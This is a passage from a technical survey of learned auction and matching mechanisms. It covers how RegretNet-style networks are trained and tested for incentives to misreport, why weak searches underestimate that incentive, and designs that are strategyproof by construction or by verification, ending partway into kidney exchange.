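A seller has two items and one buyer, whose value for each item is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she prices each item separately, the best price is 0.5 and she earns 0.5 on average. If she sells the items only as a pair, for about 0.82, she earns 0.544. The best possible rule, which Manelli and Vincent characterised in 2006, offers either item for 0.67 or both for 0.86, and earns her 0.549.

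With other distributions, the best rule can need infinitely many lotteries, or the seller's best revenue can fall when the buyer values the items more. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) lists cases of both from earlier work.

Exact solutions are rare for auctions with several bidders and several items. According to *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (2025), the only earlier closed-form solution was Andrew Yao's, published in 2017. It covers two items when each value can take only two levels. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues solved the two-level case for any number of bidders and items, provided all values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

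They also proved that the problem is #P-hard when the number of possible levels can grow, so it is at least as hard as counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. This holds for one buyer with many items and for two items with many buyers.

The standard test case has two bidders and two items, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The optimal auction for this case is still unknown, but Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, proved that no strategyproof auction can earn more than 0.892 on average. Selling each item in a separate Myerson auction earns 0.833, so a better strategyproof auction could raise revenue by at most about 7 per cent.

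### How RegretNet learns an auction

For each item, RegretNet's allocation network outputs one score for every bidder and one for leaving the item unsold, then rescales them into probabilities that add up to 1. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of what her expected allocation is worth according to her bid. Whatever parameters training produces, no item sells twice and no honest bidder expects to pay more than her allocation is worth to her, but strategyproofness depends on training.

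Write $v_i$ for bidder $i$'s true values, $v_i'$ for a false bid, $v_{-i}$ for the other bidders' values, and $u_i$ for the value of what she gets minus her payment. Her expected regret is

$$\mathrm{rgt}_i=\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_{v_i'}\,u_i\big(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i})\big)-u_i\big(v_i;(v_i,v_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

and training minimises

$$-\,\text{revenue}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i+\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i\Big)^2$$

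where the hats mark estimates, and $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ set the size of the penalty. Dütting and colleagues trained on batches of 128 sampled auctions:

1. For each bidder, the program starts from a trial bid and changes it 25 times, each time in the direction that raises her utility. This is gradient ascent.
2. It calculates how much she gains from the resulting lie.
3. It adjusts both networks to reduce the quantity above.
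4. After every 100 batches, it raises each $\lambda_i$ by $\rho$ times the regret that remains.

The last step increases the penalty on regret the longer the regret persists. If $\rho$ is 1 and a bidder's regret stays at 0.01, her $\lambda_i$ rises by 0.01 at every update, until the penalty outweighs the extra revenue.

In five single-bidder auctions with known solutions, RegretNet's revenue came within about 1 per cent of the optimum. In two of them it was slightly above the optimum, which is possible only because some regret remained. In the standard two-bidder, two-item auction it earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best strategyproof rule found by earlier computer searches. Dütting and colleagues thought it very unlikely that such small regret explained the difference. A network that is strategyproof by construction has since earned 0.876, which supports their view.

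Other researchers soon built on the design. ALGnet treats training as a game between an auctioneer and a second network that learns to lie. CITransNet also uses background information about bidders and items. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) introduced RegretFormer, which can handle auctions of different sizes and replaces the hand-tuned penalty with a regret budget. The designer states how much regret she will accept as a share of revenue, and training adjusts the penalty to stay within that limit. However, training and testing can measure only the regret that a search finds.

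### How a search misses a profitable lie

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Suppose Iris values an item at 0.80 and her only rival bids 0.55. An honest bid wins but gains her nothing, while a bid just above 0.55 gains her almost 0.25, so her regret is 0.25.

Gradient ascent can miss Iris's best bid, which is near 0.55, in several ways. If the search starts below 0.55, it stays there because she loses with every nearby bid. If it starts at 0.80 and moves in steps of 0.1, it goes to 0.7, 0.6 and then 0.5, where she loses and the search gets stuck. If it takes 100 steps of 0.001 from the same start, it only reaches 0.70 and finds a gain of 0.10.

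A trained network's outputs change more smoothly than this, but they can still have flat stretches and steep edges. With ten items, the search also has to adjust ten numbers at once.

A search tests only some of the possible lies, so estimated regret can never exceed true regret. An exhaustive search is practical only for a few items. A program that tries 1,000 levels for each item must test 1,000 bids per bidder for one item, a million for two, and $10^{30}$ for ten, and it must repeat this for every test auction.

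### New measurements of the same networks

You et al. found that each research team had chosen its own search settings. RegretNet's test used 1,000 random starting bids and took 2,000 steps from each. ALGnet's used 300 starts and 300 steps from each, at a hundredth of RegretNet's learning rate, which sets the step size. RegretFormer's used a single start and 1,000 steps, at RegretNet's rate. You et al. then tested each network with all three sets of settings, in auctions with three bidders and ten items.

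| Network tested | Regret with RegretNet's settings | Regret with ALGnet's settings | Regret with RegretFormer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

RegretFormer's measured regret rose from 0.00517 to 0.14402, a factor of 28, when the search took ALGnet's smaller steps. With the same settings, the search found only a quarter as much regret in RegretNet as it had with RegretNet's own settings. None of the three searches found the most regret in every network, so agreeing on one of them would not solve the problem.

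The amount of computing also matters. These are results for ALGnet with five bidders and ten items:

| Starting bids | Steps from each | Hours | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.00015 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.1 | 0.00261 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 31.3 | 0.00510 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 216.9 | 0.00524 |

The 217-hour search found 35 times as much regret as the 3-hour search. The error is smaller in ALGnet's usual test, which uses the 9-hour settings and finds about half of the regret. But a researcher who ran only the 3-hour search could not have told from the result that it was so far off.

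### Searching one item at a time

To find profitable lies faster, You and colleagues change a bidder's bid on one item at a time and keep her other bids honest. With 1,000 bid levels and ten items, this takes 10,000 trials per bidder instead of $10^{30}$. The bidder could tell any of these one-item lies, so her true regret must be at least the gain from the most profitable one. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, this lower bound was 0.00217. The network's own test had given 0.00156, which was therefore too low.

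A bidder may gain more by lying about several items together, so the method starts gradient ascent from each one-item lie and from a bid that combines them all. With ten items, that makes 11 starting points. In the five-bidder auction, this method found regret of 0.00525 in 1.2 hours, about the same as the regret found by the 217-hour search. In auctions small enough to search exhaustively, its results matched the exhaustive search almost exactly.

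| Network | Bidders and items | Regret with original search | Regret with new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 3 and 10 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| CITransNet | 3 and 10 | 0.00024 | 0.00482 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |
| RegretFormer, strict budget | 2 and 2 | 0.00004 | 0.01831 |

RegretNet did well under the new search, probably because its original test was so thorough. RegretFormer had the highest reported revenue with three bidders and ten items, 6.18 compared with about 5.55 for RegretNet and ALGnet. Its regret now appears to be about 6 per cent of that revenue, so much of the advantage may come from charging honest bidders more than a strategyproof auction could. The strict budget in the last row was meant to keep regret to 0.01 per cent of revenue, but the new search found about 2 per cent.

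Besides running their own search, Ivanov et al. tested the best lies found against one network on another, and the results supported their claims. You et al. consider such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a lie that works against one network may not work against another.

Training may make the problem worse. If the search used in training misses a profitable lie, the penalty does not discourage it, and training rewards any extra revenue that comes from leaving it profitable. The finished network may then have little regret that this search can find but a lot that it misses. An and Du note that stronger searches also depend on which deviations they consider, and that a network can overfit to them.

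### Why a failed attack is weaker than a proof

A profitable lie proves that an auction rule is not strategyproof, and anyone can check it by running the auction twice, once with the truthful bid and once with the lie. A search that finds no such lie may have missed one, so its estimate of the incentive to lie is a lower bound that a better search could raise.

The new figures are also estimates. Profitable lies were harder to find for RegretFormer, so the improved search needed 251 starting points, compared with 11 for RegretNet and ALGnet. An even better search might find more than 0.3658.

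Revenue provides a different kind of test. Jiang and colleagues proved their revenue ceiling of 0.892 using duality, a standard optimisation technique. A strategyproof auction must satisfy one constraint for each combination of a true value, a lie and the rivals' bids. Duality assigns a weight to each constraint. Any set of weights that meets a certain balancing condition gives an upper limit on the revenue of every strategyproof auction, and better weights give a lower limit.

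A neural network searches for good prices, and its structure ensures that they always balance. If training goes badly, the ceiling is higher than necessary but still valid. The ceiling was 1.186 with two value levels per item and 0.892 with 50 levels.

When Jiang and colleagues trained RegretNet on the standard auction, their version earned 0.908 with a measured regret of only 0.001. That revenue is above the ceiling for truthful auctions, so some bidder must be able to gain by lying, though the proof does not show which lie would work. The original RegretNet earned 0.878, which does not exceed the ceiling, so the same argument does not apply to it.

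The revenue ceiling and the search for profitable lies can reveal different problems. With a looser regret budget, RegretFormer earned 0.902 in the same auction, more than any strategyproof auction could. With the strict budget it earned 0.862, which a strategyproof auction could also earn, and only the improved search revealed the regret.

An auction can pass both tests and still reward bidders for lying. Only a proof about the auction's rule can exclude this. Either the network's structure guarantees that bidders can't gain by lying, or a program verifies this for the trained network. Verification took 21 to 100 minutes for some single-item networks.

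### Whether small regret matters

A seller might reply that incentives to lie don't matter if the gains are tiny and profitable lies are hard to find. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, the best estimate of regret is about 0.005, while the average bidder pays about 1.35, so the gain is at most 0.4 per cent of her payment. Few people would bother to pursue it, since a bidder would have to know the network and her rivals' bids, and then work out the right combination of ten false values.

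Software would have less trouble finding lies. The improved search took 0.27 hours to find lies against ALGnet for all three bidders in 10,000 ten-item auctions, or about a tenth of a second per auction. The language models that filed students' school lists mostly failed to find profitable lies by reasoning, but an automated bidder with a copy of the network could run the researchers' own search program, which is too fast for the time it takes to protect the auction.

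If a seller keeps the network secret, a bidder has to learn how it behaves from the auctions she takes part in. Learning this way could be practical in online advertising, where auctions are frequent. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking the auction.

Uncertainty about rivals' bids protects the seller better. A bidder who must bid before seeing the others' bids cannot pick the best lie for each case, so her average gain is at most her average regret, however capable her software is. If true regret is 0.005, no single bidder can gain more than that on average against honest rivals.

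The reply therefore depends on measuring regret accurately. A seller who trusted RegretFormer's original test would have estimated regret at less than 0.1 per cent of revenue, when it was at least 6 per cent.

The limit on regret also assumes that the other bidders are honest, because the tests draw rivals' bids from the distribution of true values. If several automated bidders misreport, the network receives combinations of bids that may have been rare in training, and the measured regret no longer applies. The seller's revenue figures would also be wrong, since they assume honest bids. A strategyproof auction avoids this problem because honest bidding is each bidder's best strategy whatever the others bid.

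### Looking inside a trained auction

In November 2026, Kong and colleagues tried to audit a trained auction, a CITransNet for two bidders and five items, by examining its internal workings. At one layer, the network represents each bidder-item pair by 64 numbers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of 512 features, of which at most 32 are active at a time. When they put the rewritten numbers back into the auction, payments changed by only 0.0005 on average, so the features preserve nearly everything the auction uses.

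A language model then wrote a short description of each feature and chose an outcome related to it, such as revenue or a bidder's utility. A separate copy of the model used the descriptions to predict when the features would be active in other auctions. The features were active in about half the cases. The copy was right in 63 per cent of the cases it predicted would be active, and it found 67 per cent of the active ones. When the descriptions were shuffled among features, these figures fell to 51 and 46 per cent. The descriptions carry some information, but many are poor.

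In the more convincing test, Kong and colleagues changed the features directly, switching each one off, halving it and doubling it. They found that 165 of the 512 moved their chosen outcome steadily in the predicted direction. They then searched again for profitable lies. Strengthening 26 of these 165 features raised estimated regret, and strengthening 17 lowered it. Doubling one of the 26, a feature that is active when a bidder wins an item and pays little for it, raised regret by about 0.03.

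In a network trained on single-item auctions, one feature was almost inactive when Myerson's auction would leave the item unsold, so the network had learned something like a minimum price from examples alone. Doubling this feature moved the network's allocations and payments slightly closer to Myerson's, and removing it moved them slightly further away.

These experiments show what parts of one network do in the auctions tested, which could help a designer find and fix a problem, but they cannot establish that the auction is strategyproof. To measure regret, Kong and colleagues used 20 starting bids and 200 steps, repeated three times. CITransNet's original test used 100 starting bids and 200 steps, and in larger auctions it detected only a twentieth of the regret that the improved search later found.

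With a search this short, an apparent fall in regret is hard to interpret. Strengthening a feature may remove a profitable lie, or it may only stop gradient ascent from finding the lie. An apparent rise is better evidence because the lies found are real, though some may have been just as profitable before the change. Running the improved search on the altered networks could at least partly separate these explanations.

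## Learned rules that are exactly strategyproof

A seller who wants proof that a rule is strategyproof, not just an estimate of regret, has four options. She can restrict the network to rules that never reward lying, whatever its parameters. She can train it freely, have a program check every possible bid, and repair any faults. She can use the network only as a hint about what a good rule looks like, then prove a theorem about that rule. Or she can ask a language model for a rule in code short enough for a person to analyse.

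### One buyer and a fixed menu

RochetNet, the network for a single buyer, learns a list of offers. Suppose it has learned the four offers below, and a buyer values item A at 0.8 and item B at 0.4. The last column shows each offer's value to her minus its price.

| Offer | Chance of A | Chance of B | Price | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
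| B and a lottery for A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

If she is honest, the rule gives her both items and she gains 0.30. If she claims to value B at only 0.1, she gets A alone and gains 0.25. If she claims to value A at 0.3 and B at 0.9, she gets the third offer and gains 0.20. Every other lie also leads to one of these four rows.

The proof for any menu takes two lines. Write $x_k$ for the chances of each item in offer $k$, $t_k$ for its price and $v$ for her true values. Honesty, and a lie that leads to offer $j$, give her respectively

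$$\max_k\,(x_k\cdot v-t_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_j\cdot v-t_j$$

The second number is one of those over which the first takes the maximum, so it cannot be larger.

With one buyer, a menu can represent any strategyproof rule. The menu lists every combination of items and price that some report would produce. An honest buyer must get the best entry for her, since otherwise she could gain by submitting a different report. *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* uses a related result that Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1985. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest buyer's gain is a convex function of her values, with slopes equal to her chances of getting each item. RochetNet's only limitation is that its menu is finite, so it can't exactly represent some optimal rules that need infinitely many lotteries.

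### Several bidders

With several bidders, each can have her own menu, with prices that may depend on her rivals' bids but not on her own. *A General Statistical Framework for Designing Strategy-proof Assignment Mechanisms* (Narasimhan and Parkes, 2016) builds a learning method on this idea for problems in which each participant gets at most one item. A rule for such a problem is strategyproof if and only if each participant gets her favourite item at prices she cannot influence. The rule must also never give the same item to two people, which is the harder condition to meet.

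Suppose a network has learned to offer a single painting to each of two bidders at half the other's bid. Iris values the painting at 0.8 and Jon at 0.6, and both bid honestly. Her price is 0.3 and his is 0.4, so both want to buy. If the seller cancels the sale whenever both want to buy, Iris could gain by bidding 1.3. Jon's price would rise to 0.65, he would no longer want to buy, and she would get the painting for 0.3.

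Narasimhan and Parkes therefore use a stricter test. For each participant, the program checks whether any report she could make would cause a clash, given the others' reports. If so, she gets nothing. Her own report cannot change the result of this check, so she has no reason to lie and the rule stays strategyproof. But in the painting example, a bid equal to the rival's always causes a clash, so neither bidder ever gets the painting. The rule is useful only if the learned prices almost never clash.

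GemNet, a network for auctions with several bidders and items, also learns a separate menu for each bidder. After training, a program changes the prices so that no item sells twice. According to *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, the program does this on a grid of bids and covers the bids in between by relying on a limit to how fast the network's outputs can change.

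Affine maximisers avoid clashes by putting whole allocations, which say who gets what, on one common list. Each bidder $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and each allocation $a$ has a constant $\lambda(a)$. The rule picks the allocation with the highest total

$$\sum_i w_i v_i(a)+\lambda(a)$$

where $v_i(a)$ is what bidder $i$ says the allocation is worth to her. If $a^*$ is the allocation it picks, she pays

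$$p_i=\frac{1}{w_i}\Big[\max_a\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}w_jv_j(a)+\lambda(a)\Big)-\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}w_jv_j(a^*)+\lambda(a^*)\Big)\Big]$$

Her payment is the weighted loss that her presence causes to everyone else, divided by her own weight. Her utility is her true value for $a^*$ minus this payment. It equals the total at $a^*$, computed with her true values and divided by $w_i$, minus a term that depends only on the others' bids. An honest bid makes the rule pick the allocation with the highest such total, so she cannot gain by lying.

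Myerson's auction for Iris and Jon, in which her value ranged from 0 to 1 and his from 0 to 2, is an affine maximiser. Both weights are 1, and the constants are −0.5 if Iris wins, −1 if Jon wins and 0 if nobody does. With bids of 0.8 from Iris and 1.2 from Jon, adding the constants gives totals of 0.3 if Iris wins, 0.2 if Jon wins and 0 if nobody does. Iris therefore wins and pays 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, as before.

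A network can learn the weights, the constants and the list of allocations without affecting the proof of strategyproofness. However, affine maximisers can only multiply bids by constants and add constants to them. Myerson's formula generally transforms bids nonlinearly when values are not uniformly distributed, so this family excludes some good auctions.

### Ads and posts in one feed

*MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias et al., 2026) applies a simpler version of this idea to social media feeds, where an ad's clicks depend on what surrounds it. An ad for outdoor equipment may get many clicks just below a friend's hiking post. If the advertiser raises its bid, a system that arranges the whole feed might move the ad to the top, away from that post, where it would get fewer clicks. The advertiser would then have a reason to bid less than a click is worth to it.

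In the main simulation, each feed has 24 places and contains six of ten candidate ads. There are about $10^{26}$ possible feeds, too many to compare, so a transformer, the type of network behind language models, proposes 32. It uses information about the user, the ads and the posts, but not the bids. The auction then uses the bids to pick the best of the 32 feeds, counting both the value of ad clicks and the benefit users get from posts. Each advertiser pays for the loss it causes to others, computed over the same 32 feeds. Since nobody's bid affects which feeds are proposed, the proof for affine maximisers applies.

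The transformer produces its list of feeds without seeing the bids. Its training reward is the welfare of the best feed on the list for each set of bids, averaged over eight sampled sets. A feed that is mediocre for most bids can therefore be worth including if it is the best on the list for unusual ones.

| Method | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| 32 random feeds | 27.2 |
| 32 feeds ranked by quality | 30.7 |
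| Two earlier networks, trained with a regret penalty | 31.1 |
| Transformer, 32 feeds | 32.1 |
| Transformer, 256 feeds | 32.5 |
| Step-by-step search that sees the bids | 32.2 |

The transformer produced more welfare than the two earlier networks, under which advertisers could gain about 10 per cent of their utility by lying. With 256 feeds, it did slightly better than a search that builds one feed with full knowledge of the bids. One of the earlier networks collected more revenue, 3.26 compared with 2.76, but that figure assumes advertisers bid honestly even though they could gain by lying. Elahi and colleagues had to adapt both networks to their setting, and all the data are synthetic.

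The proof also assumes that the platform knows how often users will click each ad in each feed. In the simulation, a formula supplies these rates. A real platform has to estimate them, and an advertiser who knows of an error in the estimates may be able to gain by misreporting. The guarantee covers only one auction at a time. If the platform retrains the transformer on past bids, an advertiser's bid today may affect which feeds are on the list next month.

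### Learning who chooses first

A matching market usually has no prices to adjust, so Maruo and colleagues train a network to set the order of a serial dictatorship. The network scores each participant using public facts about all of them, and people on both sides choose in order of their scores. The rankings they report do not affect the order, so no one can gain by lying, whatever the network's parameters. The resulting matching is also always Pareto-efficient.

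The network learns from past matchings that officials consider good, even if nobody can say exactly what makes them good. Ordinary training does not work with serial dictatorship, because a small change in a score either changes nothing or swaps two people in the order. Maruo and colleagues wrote the procedure as a series of matrix operations and used a smoothed version of sorting during training, but the rule sorts normally when it is in use.

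This guarantee comes with a loss of stability. In one test, the network learned from matchings produced by deferred acceptance. With ten workers and ten firms, 11.1 per cent of all worker–firm pairs blocked the network's matching, compared with 12.3 per cent for a random order. With 200 on each side, the figures were 9.0 and 9.4 per cent.

A much better order existed in these simulations. Participants preferred partners whose public facts were close to their own, so the closest worker and firm are each other's first choice. Once they leave, the closest remaining pair are each other's first choice, and so on. If the workers choose in order from the closest pair to the most distant, the matching is stable. Serial dictatorship could therefore have done much better in this setting, and the improvement was small because the network did not learn such an order. In a real market, public facts are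 a weaker guide to what people want, and such an order may be impossible to work out in advance.

The proof assumes that nobody can falsify the public facts, which could include gender or income. It holds even if the network always lets one group choose first, so an authority would have to check the learned order separately for fairness.

### Checking every possible bid

The networks described so far are strategyproof because of how they are built. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (October 2026), Guo, Liu and Conitzer instead train an ordinary network and check it afterwards. They study single-item auctions in which bidders' values are correlated, so the seller can learn something about Jon's value from Iris's bid.

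If the seller applies Myerson's idea directly, she gives the item to the bidder from whom she expects the most revenue, given all the bids. Iris might then win with a bid of 0.5 but lose with 0.6, because her higher bid also raises the revenue the seller expects from Jon. A single-item auction without lotteries is strategyproof if a winner who raises her bid would still win (monotonicity), the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, and losers pay nothing. A monotone allocation determines these payments, so only the allocation needs checking.

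1. A network with two layers of 20 units learns to imitate the seller's preferred choices on sampled bids. It is too small to copy fine detail, which is where most violations of monotonicity occur.
2. A solver searches for the largest raise that would turn a winner into a loser. If no bidder has one, the network is monotone for every possible set of bids.
3. If the solver finds violations, the researchers train the network further with a penalty on them.
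4. If violations remain, a program repairs the price during the auction. With the other bids fixed, it finds the highest bid at which the winner would lose, and sells to her only above that.

Suppose that, for some bid by Jon, the network gives Iris the item if she bids between 0.40 and 0.55 or above 0.62. The repaired price is 0.62. If she bids 0.50, the item now stays unsold. The seller loses a sale, but Iris no longer has a reason to bid low.

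The solver can cover infinitely many bids because each unit in the network either passes on its input unchanged or outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and the solver can deal at once with all the bids that produce those states. Forty units have about a trillion combinations of states. The solver uses mixed-integer programming, which can rule out large groups of combinations together, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

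Guo and colleagues tested the method on 65 distributions of values. They generated 40 at random and built seven from magic squares, in which every row and column has the same sum. They designed another 12 to make the method fail, took three from real auctions, and defined the last three with smooth formulas. They also calculated a revenue ceiling that no strategyproof auction of this kind can exceed. The table gives the average shortfall from that ceiling for the random distributions and for the magic squares with two bidders.

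| Auction | Two bidders (17 distributions) | Three bidders (10) | Five bidders (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.26% | 0.36% | 0.87% |
| RegretNet with verification | 2.7% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Second-price auction with the best minimum price | 4.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Myerson's auction, ignoring correlation | 4.3% | 3.8% | 2.4% |

The small network's revenue is close to the upper bound, so no other auction could earn much more. The comparison with RegretNet is less informative. The small network was trained on the exact distribution of values, whereas RegretNet was trained only on samples. Both had the same number of training steps, but RegretNet's networks were larger, and the researchers did not tune RegretNet extensively. With five bidders, the verified RegretNet did worse than a second-price auction.

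The method rarely needed its repair step. With two bidders, a single training run produced a monotone network for every distribution except two of those designed to be difficult. With three to five bidders, at least six runs in ten succeeded. For one of the two difficult distributions, the highest revenue from 100 training runs was 0.452 without repair or extra training on violations, and 0.463 with both, compared with an upper bound of 0.468.

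On the distributions from real auctions, the network fell 2 per cent short of the ceiling on average, compared with 22 per cent for the second-price auction. One of these distributions came from only 13 eBay auctions in which the same two people had bid for second-hand electronic organisers. The network was tested on new bids drawn from the same distribution, so the result does not show what the seller would earn from the next pair of bidders. The check for monotonicity does not use the distribution, so each bidder's best strategy is still to bid their true value even if bidders' values change, though the seller may earn less.

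Guo and colleagues also show that some networks that are monotone by construction can lose revenue. Suppose two cases are equally likely: the first bidder's value is 1 and the second's is 0, or the first's is 0.5 and the second's is a tiny positive amount. The seller should offer the first bidder a price of 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, for average revenue of 0.75. One common design guarantees monotonicity by giving each bidder a score that rises with her own bid and falls with her rivals' bids. Such a network cannot lower the first bidder's price when the second bids more, so it earns at most about 0.5.

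Verification avoids this loss, but checking the researchers' version of RegretNet became slow with five bidders and 50 units in each layer instead of 20. The method also depends on monotonicity, a condition that involves one number per bidder. The method also works for several identical units if each bidder wants only one, but there is no equally simple test when bidders have separate values for different items.

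### A learned guess and an ordinary proof

*Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* uses a trained network to look for a pricing rule, rather than as the final rule. Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka considered a seller with several items and one buyer who wants only one of them. They trained RochetNet on three small cases and plotted its allocations. In each case, the buyer got her favourite item when her value for it exceeded a threshold, which suggested that the seller should charge the same price for every item.

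This was surprising in the second case because the two items had very different distributions. The probability that the buyer's value was below $x$ was $\sqrt{x}$ for one item and $x^2$ for the other, so the second was worth twice as much on average. The researchers proved that a single price is optimal for any number of items if the buyer's values are independent and between 0 and 1, and the value of each item $j$ is below $x$ with probability $x^{\alpha_j}$.

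The price itself is easy to find. Let $A$ be the sum of the $\alpha_j$. The buyer's highest value is below $p$ with probability $p^A$, so a price of $p$ earns $p(1-p^A)$ on average. This is largest at

$$p=(A+1)^{-1/A}$$

For two items with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, $A$ is 2, the price is 0.577 and the average revenue is 0.385. In the second case, $A$ is 2.5 and both items cost about 0.61.

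The hard part is showing that no other menu earns more. For this, the researchers used duality, which also gave the revenue ceiling for two bidders and two items. They approximated the functions that define the ceiling by computer, first with linear programming and then with neural networks. The graphs of these functions had simple shapes, so the researchers could guess exact formulas for them. These formulas give a ceiling exactly equal to the revenue from the single price, which proves that the price is optimal.

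A second theorem concerns values spread evenly between $c$ and $c+1$. A single price is optimal if and only if $c$ is at most a threshold that depends on the number of items. The threshold is 1 for two items, about 1.31 for three and about 1.57 for four.

This approach gives the strongest result, since it proves both that the rule is strategyproof and that no other strategyproof rule earns more. It also leaves no network to check. But it works only when the optimal rule is simple enough for a person to recognise in a graph. Hashimoto and colleagues admit that, in hindsight, someone might have found their rule without a computer.

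### Rules written as readable code

*An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), also by Guo, Liu and Conitzer, describes a search for rules that people can read from the start. A language model receives some earlier programs and writes a new one. A hand-written routine then corrects the program so that it is strategyproof, and a simulation scores the result. The program joins a collection that supplies examples for later prompts.

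As a test, the researchers asked language models for a formula to decide who wins Myerson's single-item auction. GPT-3.5 Turbo began with simple guesses, such as the bid itself, and arrived at Myerson's virtual value after about 200 rounds. Stronger models produced the formula within one or two rounds and attributed it to Myerson, so they had recalled it rather than discovered it. GPT-4o stopped recalling it when the researchers removed the sentence "You are a mechanism design expert" from the prompt.

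A harder task was to return money to bidders. When four people compete for two identical items and there is no seller, the payments that keep their bids honest would otherwise be wasted. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these payments total 0.8 on average. A known rule returns about 0.49 of that 0.8. The best program written by the language model alone returned 0.58, and one written to imitate a neural network returned 0.59. The neural network itself returned 0.63, slightly more than either of these readable programs.

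The correcting routine, not the language model, provides strategyproofness here. For auctions with correlated bidders, the routine starts with the highest possible bid, lowers it in steps of 0.00001 until the winner would lose, and sets the price there. A program that changes its decision between two steps could escape this check. Such a fault would rarely matter in practice, but guaranteeing strategyproofness for every bid still requires someone to analyse the program. Code makes this analysis easier, although the models often used machine-learning functions, such as sigmoids and convolutions, that are hard to interpret in an auction.

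### Formal proofs of mechanisms and their code

Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean can catch errors in proofs and help ensure that software matches the rule the proof covers. In 2015 Caminati, Kerber, Lange and Rowat used Isabelle to study the combinatorial Vickrey auction, in which people can bid on bundles of items. They proved basic properties, such as that the auction never charges a negative price, and generated executable code from the verified specification. Parcoursup, by contrast, runs a program that its developers could not verify directly.

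The work needed for a formal guarantee depends on how often someone has to prove it. The two-line argument about menus covers every menu that RochetNet could learn, so one formal proof would be enough if the code that picks the buyer's best entry were also verified. The same is true of affine maximisers and learned serial dictatorships. A network that depends on a solver's check needs a new check each time someone retrains it.

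In November 2026, AI systems wrote Lean-checked proofs of major open theorems, so writing a formal proof is no longer the obstacle it was for Parcoursup's developers. This would probably help most with the readable programs. A language model could write a rule and prove it monotone for all bids, and checking the proof in Lean would replace the routine that tests prices in small steps. If proofs become easy enough to produce, designers could also move beyond menus and affine maximisers to rules that each need their own proof.

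Better provers cannot help with rules that are not strategyproof, such as the version of RegretNet that earned more than any truthful auction can. They also cannot get around Roth's theorem that no stable matching mechanism is strategyproof for all participants. Verifying trained networks may still take a lot of computation, because a network with many units may have no short proof that it is monotone, even if it is.

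People also have to read the theorems the AI has proved, because Lean would accept a correct proof whichever assumptions the theorem makes. A formal theorem about the feed auction would have to state whether click rates are exact or estimated, and one about learned serial dictatorship would have to state which facts participants cannot change. Human review can lag behind the proofs, as it has in EconCSLib.

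## Strategyproof matching that takes a prediction as advice

A rule that never rewards lying must often produce a worse allocation than a planner with full information could choose. For some problems, researchers have proved how much worse. Since 2022, they have also tried to recover part of the loss by giving the rule a prediction, such as a trained network's estimate of the best allocation. Kidney exchange is an example of how large the loss can be without a prediction.

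### Why hospitals hide patients

Many people with kidney failure have a relative who would donate a kidney but is incompatible. Two such pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other's patient. An exchange programme pools pairs from many hospitals and looks for as many swaps as possible. Because most countries forbid payment for organs, the programme cannot use prices to reward honesty.

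A hospital that cares only about its own patients may hide some pairs from the programme and match them internally. *Mix and Match* (2010), an early version of the main study of this problem, cites reports that hospitals were already making internal swaps instead of the ones the programme had assigned. The journal version, by Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues (2013), gives an example with two hospitals, here called North and South. Seven pairs are arranged in a row, and each can swap only with its neighbours.

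| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | North | South | South | North | North | North | South |

At most three swaps are possible, so at least one pair is left out. Suppose the programme always makes as many swaps as it can. If it leaves out one of North's pairs, North can hide pairs 5 and 6. The programme then matches 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, North swaps 5 and 6 itself, and all four of its patients get kidneys. If the programme leaves out one of South's pairs, South can hide pairs 2 and 3 and get kidneys for all three of its patients.

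Hiding pairs does not reduce the number of transplants in this example, but a rule that prevents hiding can. Suppose a strategyproof rule without lotteries leaves out one of North's pairs. In a smaller market where North really has only pairs 1 and 4, two swaps are possible, but the rule cannot make both, because North could then gain in the full market by hiding pairs 5 and 6. The same argument applies to South. Every such rule therefore makes at most half of the possible swaps in some market.

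Randomisation can reduce this conflict, but the same example shows that even a randomised strategyproof rule must sometimes fall short of the maximum by a factor of 8/7. The 2010 version incorrectly gave this bound as 4/3.

### Mix-and-Match

Ashlagi and colleagues designed a randomised rule that is strategyproof and makes at least half of the maximum number of swaps on average in every market:

1. Flip a coin for each hospital to put it on one of two sides.
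2. Allow swaps only within a hospital or between hospitals on opposite sides, and require as many internal swaps as possible at every hospital.
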